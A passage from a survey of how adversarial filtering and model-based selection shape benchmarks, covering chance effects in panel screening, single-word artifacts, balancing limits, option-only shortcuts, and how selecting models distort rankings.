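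Chance also distorts the panel's score on the questions it has screened. If five models guess and the builder keeps questions with at most one right answer, the models' recorded accuracy on the kept questions is about 11%. If they guess again on the same questions, their accuracy returns to 20%. A low score from the original screening run is therefore no evidence that the screen removed shortcuts. The builder needs new runs, preferably with models not on the panel.

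HLE shows the same effect. It included exact-answer questions only if every model on the panel got them wrong, yet models from the panel later scored above zero, partly because their answers vary from one run to the next. Researchers can see how much of a prompted model's failure was luck by asking it the same questions again, whereas with AdversarialQA they had to retrain the selecting model.

Contributors to HLE could also revise a question and try again. The organisers encouraged them to change details, such as the number of options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This can remove lucky guesses, but it also gives a fairly easy question more chances to pass. If six models each have an even chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, at most one is right in about 11% of trials. With five slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes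 rises to 44%.

The organisers kept the questions that panel models later answered correctly. They caution that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

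## Whether the shortcuts go away

Selection made most of the datasets described so far harder for models, but partial-input baselines usually still scored above chance on them. How serious that is depends on which patterns count as shortcuts.

### A test for single-word artifacts

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) treat every correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious in tasks that require understanding the whole input. A feature is usually the presence of a word. "Amazing", for example, occurs mostly in favourable film reviews, but it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature makes any label more likely than another. With three labels, each should then make up a third of the examples that contain a given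 word.

Real data never fits this exactly, so they test whether the deviation is larger than chance would produce. If n examples contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a certain label, and p₀ is the share expected from an uninformative word, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose a word occurs in 400 NLI pairs, of which 180 are contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.45, p₀ is 1/3, the denominator is 0.0236, and z is about 4.95. For one word chosen in advance, any z above 2.33 would be significant at the 1% level. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and hundreds of them would pass that threshold by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000, which raises the threshold to about 4.96. The word in this example falls just below that threshold, but would pass it if 181 of its 400 pairs were contradictions.

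A frequent word can pass with only a small imbalance. A word that occurs 40,000 times passes if 34.5% of its occurrences have the same label. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which would not rank near the top by p̂ alone. Models do learn such weak associations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI, comparing the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 that had the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may rely on these words less in full sentences.

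Collecting more data in the same way does not help. In their two-label model of annotator bias, a writer who thinks of an example pairing a word with the unexpected label discards it with probability r and thinks of another. The share of the word's examples with the expected label is then 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5 this is 67%, however many examples the writer produces.

Selection can reduce shortcuts. The ambiguous region of SNLI's data map had far fewer significant words than a random sample of the same size, including among words with small imbalances. The two sets must be the same size because z grows with √n, so any filter that shrinks a dataset reduces the number of significant words, even if it leaves every word's share of labels unchanged.

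### How a filter can overshoot

A filter that deletes whatever a selecting model predicts can lower a correlation, remove it or reverse it. Take the same word with its 180 contradictions, and suppose the other 220 examples are half neutral and half entailment. A selecting model that has learned to predict "contradiction" from this word will cause the filter to delete mostly contradictions:

| Contradictions deleted | Contradictions among the rest | z |
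|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 4.9 |
| 30 | 40.5% | 2.9 |
| 70 | 33.3% | 0.0 |
| 140 | 15.4% | −6.1 |

After 140 deletions, the word is informative again, but now as evidence against contradiction. Retraining the classifiers after every batch, as AFLite does, partly prevents this because they stop using a word once it is balanced. A fixed panel of prompted models is not updated after deletions, so filtering with it can easily remove too many examples. The correlation can also move to another part of the input. In WANLI, the hypothesis was less predictive of the label than in MultiNLI, but the premise was more predictive.

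Rewriting examples carries a similar risk. Under strong independence assumptions, Gardner and colleagues concluded that edits remove single-word artifacts if, for each edited word, the label changes about half the time. They checked two datasets that annotators had edited. In a set of yes/no questions, the label changed 43% of the time for the median edited word, and hardly any word in the edited questions remained a significant artifact. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had artifacts much like those of the originals.

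A partial-input score well below chance is also evidence of a shortcut, because avoiding the model's answers would score above chance. If the model's accuracy is a on questions with k options, guessing at random among the options it didn't choose gives an expected accuracy of (1 − a)/(k − 1). With two options, 30% becomes 70%.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports such a case with questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right answer 38.6% of the time when shown only the four options. When Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's score fell to 16.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable as the old one. Guessing among the three options Sonnet didn't choose would score only 27.7%, so exploiting the set fully would take a better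 strategy. Looking for the option that differs most from the rest might well work, because wrong answers chosen for their similarity to the question also resemble one another.

### How far balancing can go

Balancing each individual word would still leave shortcuts that depend on combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with a sentiment dataset of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule. But a model can label all four phrases correctly by memorising the pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it will have to guess the label of "good".

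To prevent this, a builder would have to balance pairs of words too, by adding examples in which "very good" has a negative label. Once every pair is balanced, a model can learn nothing from a dataset of two-word phrases. In general, if a builder balances all combinations of words up to the length of the longest text, no learnable signal remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the shortcuts but keep the meaning, and whether a filter could find that degree.

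They also argue that some of these correlations are worth knowing. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and without further context a question about the US president is about the current one. Such assumptions sometimes fail, but readers depend on them because texts leave much unstated. A filter that uses ever stronger models will eventually remove examples where these assumptions hold.

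Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, decides which correlations matter by asking whether changing a word should change the label. If restaurant reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, both "pizza" and "delicious" will predict a positive label in their reviews. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" should not change a review's label, but changing "delicious" to "disappointing" should. A builder needs to worry about "pizza", since other reviewers may have other tastes. Eisenstein also shows that for adjectives and negations both to be uninformative about the label in this toy language, exactly half of the positive sentences and exactly half of the negative ones must contain a negation. Most correlations detectable by Gardner and colleagues' test can therefore arise without annotator bias, and telling which are harmful takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural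 Language Alike?* (2022) similarly separates features that are irrelevant to the label from those the label partly depends on, and describes the latter as more common in language tasks.

Eisenstein's distinction also answers part of Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument, because a benchmark builder who accepts it has to balance only the features that should make no difference. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation. Their worry about lost knowledge applies mainly to training data, since balancing a test doesn't remove facts, such as who the president is, from a model. But it also applies to tests of common sense, because a test without any default assumptions can't measure whether a model has them.

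They recommend evaluating models with few or no training examples from the benchmark, rather than balancing the data further, so that the models have little chance to learn the benchmark's patterns. This works only if the models have not trained on similar data elsewhere. Training on 10,000 new questions written from the benchmark's templates greatly improved LLaVA-Video-7B's score on VSI-Bench, both with and without the video.

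### Training a blind model on the test set

The blind Qwen2-7B that learned so much from VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions was part of what Brown and colleagues call the Test-set Stress-Test. They split the test questions at random into five parts and train the model on the text of four of them. The model then answers the fifth part. After five rounds, every question has a score s(x) from a model that did not train on it. For multiple-choice questions, s(x) is the probability of the right option, and for numerical ones it measures how close the answer is. Subtracting the same model's score before training separates what it learned from the test set from what it already knew:

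| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Both benchmarks with large gains consist mainly of template questions. The VSI-Bench gain hardly changes (17.0 points) when all questions about one scene stay in the same part, which prevents the model from learning about a scene from its other questions. The CV-Bench gain is less certain because the untrained model often failed to name an option and received credit for a random guess. Counting those answers as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points. On MMMU, the gain is also 5.4 points if one counts right answers instead of averaging probabilities, so that benchmark has some learnable patterns too, but they are far weaker.

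A language model's score doesn't show which cue the model used, so Brown and colleagues also train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on hand-chosen features. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, the forest relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the other parts of the test. It scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only answer frequencies. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so almost anyone could estimate the size of one without the video. A benchmark builder can drop such questions or look for objects whose sizes vary more.

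The whole procedure takes 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one graphics processor, much less time than writing 5,130 questions. A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a stronger model might learn more from the same text, and no text-only model can find patterns that involve the image.

### Iterative Bias Pruning

Brown and colleagues then used the scores to delete questions in a loop they call Iterative Bias Pruning, which works like AFLite with s(x) as the predictability score. Because s(x) is computed from the text alone, an easy question that requires the video can stay.

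For VSI-Bench, they ranked the questions by the random forest's scores. They judged the result by the gap between LLaVA-Video-7B's scores with and without the video, after it had trained on the 10,000 template questions. Random removal of the same number of questions served as a control:

| How questions were chosen for removal | Share removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 12.4 |
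| Pruning, all question types ranked together within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Pruning, the same share of every question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Pruning, the same number from each type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| At random | 54% | 12.2–12.4 |

Automated pruning widened the gap between scores with and without the video by about two points more than random removal did, and only when it worked within each question type and deleted over half of the benchmark. The hand-written filters did about twice as well. They use answer statistics to remove questions such as those about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. The remaining 2,362 questions form VSI-Bench-Debiased, on which the trained model's score falls from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it.

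Shortcuts remain in VSI-Bench-Debiased. Training LLaVA-Video-7B on the template questions raises its score without the video by 11.7 points on this set, compared with 18.8 on the full benchmark, so about three fifths of the gain remains. Removing objects of typical size may even have added a pattern, since the right answer is now less often near the average. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create such patterns, but they did not repeat the stress test on the pruned set.

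The benefit also depended on the model. For Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, the gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points, compared with 19.4 when examples were removed at random. For five other models, it changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Those five had scored lower without the video before any examples were removed, so they probably relied less on shortcuts.

The filters also reduced coverage. They deleted 324 of the 378 medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 5 of the 217 easy ones, so an overall score on the new set no longer measures the same mix of skills. Brown and colleagues therefore offer it as a separate test, not a replacement. There is no single correct set of questions to delete. Of the 200 questions the language model would remove first, only 68 are among the first 1,000 the random forest would remove.

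The stress test had found little to learn on MMMU, so pruning was expected to have no effect there. Pruning 100 questions widened the gap of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 6.7 to 7.5 points. This effect was not detectable, since a thousand random removals of the same size gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8 points. The result is only weak support for the method, because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

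### TruthfulQA and the wording of its answers

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced 817 questions about common misconceptions and selected some of them by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping most of those it got right. GPT-3 answered in its own words, so the selection affected which questions entered the benchmark but not how the options in its multiple-choice version differed from one another.

TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice form using only the answer options, not the question. The tree discards any option that implies another, because only one can be right. For example, if "Jesus turned water into wine" were right, "water can be turned into wine" would be right too. It also picks the odd one out. In practice, a language model applying both rules scored about two thirds.

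In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the benchmark's builders replied that their tests in 2021 and 2022 had found no significant use of such tricks by models, though newer models might use them. They released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question, similar in format and length where possible. Neither trick works with two options, but other cues remain. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of the true answers in this version open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Their classifier based on six surface features picks out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy.

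The pruning method kept 56% of the questions selected against GPT-3 and 65% of the others. If that selection had made the answers less revealing, one would expect the method to keep a higher share of the selected questions than of the others.

Namjoo and colleagues also checked whether their pruning changes what a model learns from the data. They trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models and tested them on 131 new questions with reversed cues, where the false answer was long and hedged and opened with a negation. Classifiers trained on the pruned TruthfulQA did significantly better than those trained on the full set for five of the nine models. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, while classifiers trained on random subsets of the same size averaged 24.2%. Chance is 50%, so the classifier that reached 45.0% probably still relied on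 the old cues. The classifier that used only the six surface features got every reversed question wrong, so picking the option it rejected would give the right answer every time.

### Answering current benchmarks from the options

Several recent studies tested whether models can find the right option on widely used benchmarks without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B on the options alone and tested it on questions it had not trained on:

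| Benchmark | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

The classifier scores higher on GoldenSwag, which was meant to repair HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues screened the questions with prompted models, but a trained model can still learn to tell human endings from machine-written ones. Removing doubtful questions may also have helped the classifier, because wrong gold labels lower its score too.

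Machine-written options probably also explain much of the result for MMLU-Pro, which extends MMLU's four options to ten by adding wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen3-4B scored 23% from the options alone when prompted without training, so most of its advantage over chance came from training. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer, yet the trained classifier scored 51% without the question or the image. That figure may be too high because Chandak and colleagues combined two subsets of MMMU-Pro that present the same questions in different forms. If copies of a question were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have memorised some answers.

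Ovcharov tested directly whether a screen built with one model holds for others. The Ukrainian examination has 11,990 four-option questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options eight times in random orders, without the question, and Ovcharov rejected every item it got right at least five times. This left 8,128 items, on which other models then tried the same task. Some models strongly prefer one position, so the last column subtracts what that habit alone would earn:

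| Model | Rejected items (sample of 200) | Kept items | Kept items, above position habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (selecting model) | 80.0% | 20.4% | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 29.2% | +0.5 |
| Nova Pro | 64.5% | 23.2% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.5% | 25.7% | +1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 32.0% | +8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.9% | 51.5% | +26.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B chose option A on 92% of the items, and A is right more often than the other letters, so without the correction the model would seem to recognise right answers. The screen worked well for most models, which did far better than chance on the rejected items and had almost no advantage over chance on the kept ones. But GPT-5.6 still answered half of the kept items correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% in a later run.

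These two models were probably using legal knowledge. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which is not legal language. A model that has learned the code can reject that option without seeing the question. An examination for judges should test such knowledge, but it should also test whether candidates can apply it to the question. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation. When Ovcharov hid a wrong option and prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro to supply it, the model reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, and it was no better at answering those items without the question.

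The form of the options can prevent shortcuts altogether. In the four-option part of LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law examinations, the options refer to statements in the question by number, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when given only these options, slightly below chance.

Some models can also reconstruct the missing question from the answer options. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks, and the strongest could recover about a quarter of the questions. *BenchMarker* therefore has the model guess the question along with the answer, then uses a second prompt to check whether the guess matches the original or at least requires the same knowledge. This helps distinguish models that infer the question from those that rely on the wording of the options.

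Withholding the options removes this shortcut without deleting any examples. On a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues had the model write its own answer and a second model compare it with the recorded one. The resulting grades agreed with the true ones at 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.26 for multiple-choice grades. Evaluators can instead show the options late. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to a model's ability as long as it reasoned only before seeing the options.

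Finally, some cues come from the prompt, so selecting different questions cannot remove them. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 questions out of random words and assigned the right answers at random. Some models scored over 95% when the right answers to the solved examples in the prompt were in the same position as the right answer to the test question. Replacing the option letters with dashes and requiring the full text of the answer brought several models close to the 25% expected by chance.

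### Which selection reduced which shortcut

Selection mostly removed the cues that the selecting model could see and use. The results so far compare as follows:

| Method | Shortcut it reduced | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing machine-written endings (SWAG, HellaSwag) | Cues its own discriminator used | Other differences between human and machine text |
| AFLite | Clues in the hypothesis (from 72.0% to 48.5% on SNLI) | About two fifths of the advantage over chance |
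| Choosing ambiguous examples | Single-word artifacts in SNLI | Combinations of words, which nobody tested |
| Rewriting easy wrong answers (VLEP) | Clues in the answers alone (from 74.2% to 59.6%) | About two fifths of the advantage over chance |
| Twenty rounds of writing against a model | Word overlap as a sign of entailment | Most of what the hypothesis gave away |
| Screening without the question | Options that models like the selecting one could recognise | Options that stronger models could recognise |
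| Iterative Bias Pruning | Some of VSI-Bench's template patterns | Patterns its forest missed, and possibly new ones |
| Filters for known cues (Audit-Prune, VSI-Bench-Debiased) | Most of the targeted cues in TruthfulQA, fewer in VSI-Bench | Cues nobody had listed |
| Keeping questions that GPT-3 got wrong (TruthfulQA) | None that anyone has shown | Giveaways in the wording of the options |

The methods in the table were checked in very different ways. VLEP's result is fairly strong because new models trained on the finished data still gained less from shortcuts. SNLI's word counts are weaker evidence because a model might learn other patterns in the same examples. The 93% on GoldenSwag is the clearest warning about screens that use prompted models.

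## Effects on model rankings and on the selecting model

Researchers use benchmarks mostly to compare models, and a test set that is hard and nearly free of shortcuts can still rank them in the wrong order. If a builder keeps only the questions that one model gets wrong, that model scores zero, and every other model's score depends on how many of those errors it shares. Suppose model A fails 100 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the builder makes a test of those 100:

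| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (selecting model) | 100 | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| C | 50 | 95% | 50 | 50% |

Model C is the best of the three, but model B scores highest on the test because the builder left out most of the questions B gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl warn that such tests encourage researchers to develop models that are "different without being better". A team could even raise its model's ranking by avoiding the selecting model's training data, so that its model makes different mistakes.

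### Filtering with eighteen models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of selecting model matters. They used AFLite, but changed it so that its classifiers never train on test examples:

1. Fine-tune the selecting model on a small part of the training data, and use it to compute embeddings of the training and test examples.
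2. Run AFLite on the remaining training examples as usual.
3. In each round, apply the same classifiers to the test examples, and remove every example whose label at least 75% of them predict correctly.

This version can remove any number of test examples in one round. In most cases, it removed more than half in the first.

The researchers used each of 18 language models to filter the validation sets of MultiNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The models dated from 2018 to 2021, and the largest had about 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers then trained fresh copies of all 18 on the full training data and tested them on every filtered set. They repeated both the filtering and the training three times and averaged the results.

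Stronger selecting models generally left harder tests. On the full MultiNLI set, the models scored between 60.2% and 90.8%. After filtering with the strongest, DeBERTa v3 Large, no model scored above 45%, where chance is 33%. Results on SNLI were similar. On the commonsense questions, most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect this is because models were further from solving those tasks, so the classifiers identified fewer easy examples.

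The ranking of the models also changed with the selecting model. Filtering the two inference sets with strong models greatly distorted the ranking. On the commonsense sets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. Models did particularly badly on sets filtered with the same model. All but the weakest, which could not fall further, dropped several places from their rank on the full set, and none rose. The copy used for filtering and the copy that was tested came from separate training runs, so the disadvantage applies to any model that starts from the same pretrained model.

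### Unfairness or noise

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable rankings. Filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or a strong filter may leave mostly questions that no model can answer, so that scores cluster near chance and tiny differences decide the order. On the inference sets filtered with the strongest models, all 18 scores fell between about 35% and 45%, an average gap of 0.6 points between neighbours. With 1,000 test examples, a score of 40% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the order of neighbouring models would be mostly luck.

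Noise can explain the scrambled rankings, but not why models fell on sets filtered with themselves. Random reshuffling would have moved some of the weaker models up, but none rose. Strong filters probably make every comparison noisier and also put the selecting model at an extra disadvantage.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same disadvantage when people wrote examples to fool a model. They trained the models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa-Large, the type of model the writers had tried to fool, scored clearly below chance. This evidence is more limited, because only two of the 18 models had served as selecting models for the existing datasets. When Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) presented the work again under the same title, they added a third method,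 TextFooler, which alters existing examples until a model fails, and again found that rankings could depend heavily on the selecting model.

### Annotator agreement on the survivors

Filtering also changed how far people agreed about the labels. Five people had labelled each example in the two inference sets, and the table gives the average rate of agreement among them, in per cent:

| Selecting model | Its accuracy on full MultiNLI | Agreement, MultiNLI survivors | Agreement, SNLI survivors |
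|---|---|---|---|
| None (full set) | – | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| MiniBERTa Small | 60.2 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Large | 85.5 | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 90.8 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

These sets include only examples on which at least three of the five people agreed. If the agreement rate is the share of people who chose the gold label, it therefore cannot go below 60%, and the drop from 88.5% to 73.2% is more than half of the largest possible drop. By contrast, agreement on the MultiNLI examples removed in the first round was between 90% and 91% for every selecting model.

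Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Disputed labels are unlikely to be the only reason for the low scores, since people still agreed on most of the labels, while no model got half of them right. But a ranking based on these examples depends heavily on cases that people disagree about. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for such examples and scoring models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers, because accuracy against a single majority label is a poor measure here.

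### The argument over static benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl argue that a benchmark should test the full range of skills that the task requires, have reliable labels, detect meaningful differences between models, and discourage harmful social biases. Selecting examples on which a model fails helps mainly with detecting differences between models. When models score around 80%, a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement of one point. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. Bowman and Dahl estimate that collecting ten labels for each of 500,000 examples would cost over $1 million, even under optimistic assumptions.

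Difficult examples are therefore useful, and a selecting model can find them easily. But a filter that pushes all scores towards chance loses this benefit, as the MultiNLI result shows. Filtering also works against the first criterion, since it can remove all the examples that test a skill the selecting model has mastered. Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary data collection, for instance by having experts fill gaps in crowdsourced tests or by paying writers a bonus for avoiding overused words.

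In his 2022 talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman went further and called the method "unfixably broken" as a way of making benchmark test sets. He described the low scores of the selecting model and its relatives as "ranking artifacts", meaning predictable patterns in a ranking that do not come from ability. He considered absolute scores just as meaningless, because the method can give a score of zero to any model that makes errors. Even debatable judgments are enough for this, because when two labels are defensible, a writer can submit whichever one the model did not choose.

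Bowman still recommends the method for collecting training data, studying where models fail and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. He and Dahl had proposed contests that measure how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each of several systems. Each system is then tested with examples meant to fool it, so none has the special disadvantage of being the selecting model.

He objects to test sets made entirely of one system's failures. This objection applies fully to round 1 of Adversarial NLI, but much less to a filter that removes only the questions every model answers correctly.

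Kiela and colleagues had already accepted part of this criticism when they introduced Dynabench. If a dataset depends too heavily on the model in the loop, they recommend many architectures, each trained with several random seeds. They used two architectures for a fourth round of inference data. They acknowledge that future models cannot take part in the selection, but argue that a varied group of models is a reasonable substitute if its members are already good at the task.

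They did not think the dependence on the selecting model was a big problem yet, because results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. RoBERTa-Large's below-chance scores make that look too optimistic. Their stronger argument is that worst-case performance matters in critical uses. That justifies looking for failures, but one model's failures show the worst case only for that model. Comparing several models on their worst cases would require searching for each model's failures separately, as in Bowman and Dahl's contests.

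### Selecting by the errors of language-model judges

Newer evidence comes from language models used as judges, which decide which of two answers to a question is better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built 2,092 such pairs by having GPT-4o plant an error in one answer. Most of the seven judges they tested scored above 90% on most measures, so the researchers made two harder subsets. Hard-Empirical contains the 245 pairs on which at least one of the seven judges was wrong. For Hard-Constructed, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote pairs without regard to the judges' errors, adding a small flaw to the good answer and some correct statements to the bad one. This produced 139 pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two types of planted error:

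| Judge | Invented facts, Hard-Empirical | Invented facts, Hard-Constructed | Omissions, Hard-Empirical | Omissions, Hard-Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 59.2 | 36.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 | 76.9 | 70.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 56.4 | 66.7 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 42.3 | 64.1 | 36.7 |
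| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 26.9 | 62.8 | 51.7 |

For invented facts, the models rank in the same order on both subsets, but the gap between best and worst shrinks from 80 points to 54. For omissions, Haiku drops from first place to last, losing its 11-point lead over Sonnet. With only 39 and 30 pairs, these changes could easily be due to chance.

The larger gaps on Hard-Empirical probably result from its selection rule. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy there works out to about 27%, so the subset consists largely of pairs that this one judge got wrong. Sonnet scored 89.7% and 76.3% on Hard-Empirical and Hard-Constructed respectively, while GPT-4o-mini scored 51.1% on Hard-Constructed. Selection therefore exaggerated the differences between strong and weak judges, whereas filtering with a strong model had narrowed them. Some of the change may come from the subsets' different mixes of errors, since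 invented facts make up 62% of Hard-Empirical and 28% of Hard-Constructed.

### When selection may favour the selecting models

Some benchmark builders keep the items that their selecting models handle well, which could raise those models' scores. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse harmful medical requests in Japanese. It keeps 1,935 of 3,350 machine-written requests, those that at least two of five models refused. The five were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, so other models from these families might be more likely to refuse the remaining requests.

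To check for this, they compared 15 models from the five families with three models from elsewhere: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Safety scores run from 1 to 10:

| Family | Models tested | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Not used for filtering | 3 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

Only Claude and GPT scored clearly above the three outside models. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both served in the filter and took the test, scored 9.06, slightly below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. The models' ranks did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.30). The researchers conclude that the high scores reflect real differences in safety.

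This is plausible, but the check is weak. With only three outside models, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the advantage could be negligible or large. Comparing families also can't show whether a model scores better because it is safer or because the filter favours it.

Comparing a model's scores on different questions is more informative. Liu and colleagues did this for the models that wrote the test conversations, after subtracting each model's and each question's average score. Gemini and Qwen models did no better on conversations written by their own family, and Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on theirs. The same method could test the filter by comparing a family's scores on requests it had refused with its scores on requests it had answered, but they report no such comparison.

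A model is more likely to be favoured when it both writes the test and marks it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and score all three models' translations into English. Every model came first on its own benchmark, with an average rank between 1.12 and 1.22, compared with 1.46 to 1.78 on the other two models' benchmarks. The bias was smaller when an independent metric scored the translations, and choosing more varied texts reduced it only partly. Writing the test does not by itself guarantee an advantage, since GPT-4o ranked sixth of seven on the judging benchmark for which it had written the flawed answers.

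### Repairs

Selecting examples with a panel of varied models spreads the disadvantage, but how it is spread depends on the selection rule. The later rounds of Adversarial NLI drew one model at random for each attempt, so no single model was the target of every example. Humanity's Last Exam required every panel model to fail on exact-answer questions, which treats the panel models fairly equally but puts them all at a disadvantage to models outside the panel. Phang and colleagues suggest running AFLite with several models together, or weighting examples by which models' filters kept them. They did not test either idea, and expect the filter would still favour examples with disputed labels.

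A simpler step is to leave the selecting model out of the comparison. This requires no extra work and removes the most misleading score, but models closely related to the selecting model remain. It also would not have made the rankings consistent in the AFLite experiments, where the order still varied when the researchers ignored each model's score on the set filtered using that model.

Keeping a random slice of the easy questions can correct the ranking itself. If the selecting model fails a share h of the pool, a model's accuracy on the whole pool is

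accuracy = h × (accuracy on the hard part) + (1 − h) × (accuracy on the easy part).

In the example that opened this section, h is 0.1. B gets 90% on both parts, so its overall accuracy is 90%. C gets 50% on the hard part and 100% on the easy part, so its overall accuracy is 95% and it ranks above B again. The builder can estimate the second term from a sample, but the sample can't be too small. With 100 easy questions, the standard error of B's estimated overall accuracy is about 2.7 points, more than half the difference between B and C. The method also requires a fixed pool and a record of how much the filter removed. Adversarial writing has no such pool, because the writers' failed attempts are not a fair sample of the task either.

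Bowman would not use a selecting model. He argues that small, carefully checked test sets are now good enough, partly because pretrained models no longer need a large training set for each benchmark. Benchmark builders can find hard questions by testing them on people who lack the necessary qualifications, which puts no model at a disadvantage but takes more human work.

Item calibration, finally, keeps the selected items but takes their difficulty into account. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, call their version Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It uses the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, in which each model has an ability θ and each item a difficulty β:

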